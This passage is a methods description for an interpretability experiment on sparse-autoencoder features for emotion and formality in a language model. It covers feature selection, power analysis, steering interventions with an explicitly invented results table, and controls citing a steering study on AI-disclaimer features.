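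**Selection.** The tester ranks primary features for emotion by the smaller of their emotion effects in formal and informal texts, and secondary features by the interaction, calculated within each scenario. The ranking doesn't use omnibus *F*. The tester then tests five candidates of each kind on the confirmation set, with a significance threshold of 0.05/10, or 0.005. For each candidate, the tester reports all four means, the three separate *F* values and the same analysis of the feature's values before the threshold or TopK rule is applied. Ranking the 50,000 primary features by their interactions is also useful, because if some of them respond to formal emotional text as selectively as the best secondary feature, the second stage isn't needed to find such features.

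A repeat of the test would need roughly 150 words for an 80% chance of finding the effect again, if the observations behind the *F* of 5.06 were separate words and the effect was as large as it appeared. Forty words per group would be slightly more than that. The groups need the same mix of adverbs, adjectives and intensifiers, and similar word frequencies. The tester measures each word after many prompts and averages the results, so that each word counts once.

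**Intervention.** The tester turns the emotion and formality features on and off in all four combinations, using the median of their natural positive values for "on". To avoid adding the SAE's reconstruction error, the edit adds only the resulting change in the system's output to the model's original activations. The whole procedure is then repeated with the secondary feature held at the value it has when both primary features are off. Invented results for the average logit of formal emotional words might look like this:

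| Secondary feature | Both off | Emotion on | Formality on | Both on | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free to change | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Held fixed | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.10 |

Turning on both features adds 0.30 more than the sum of their separate effects. Holding the secondary feature fixed reduces this excess to 0.10, so the secondary feature accounts for about two-thirds of it. The remaining 0.10 could come from other secondary features or from later layers, which are also nonlinear.

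**Controls.** The tester repeats the last step with 99 matched secondary features and compares their reductions with the 0.20. Random directions of matched size are also useful, although they do some damage themselves. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) found that random directions reduced the normal variety of words in the output by a third when they distorted the activations as much as the features did.

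Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen's experiments also show why the tester should try several steering strengths and read some of the output. A feature in Qwen3-1.7B seemed to represent chatbots' disclaimers about being an AI. Without steering, the model gave them in 87.5% of its replies to questions about its identity. At a moderate positive strength, it often replaced them with philosophical musing, and at twice that strength the disclaimers disappeared. Only a minority of the musing replies were fully coherent, and the usual checks for repetition and length missed some of the damage. They therefore added a measure of word variety, which a study of formality and emotion would need too.
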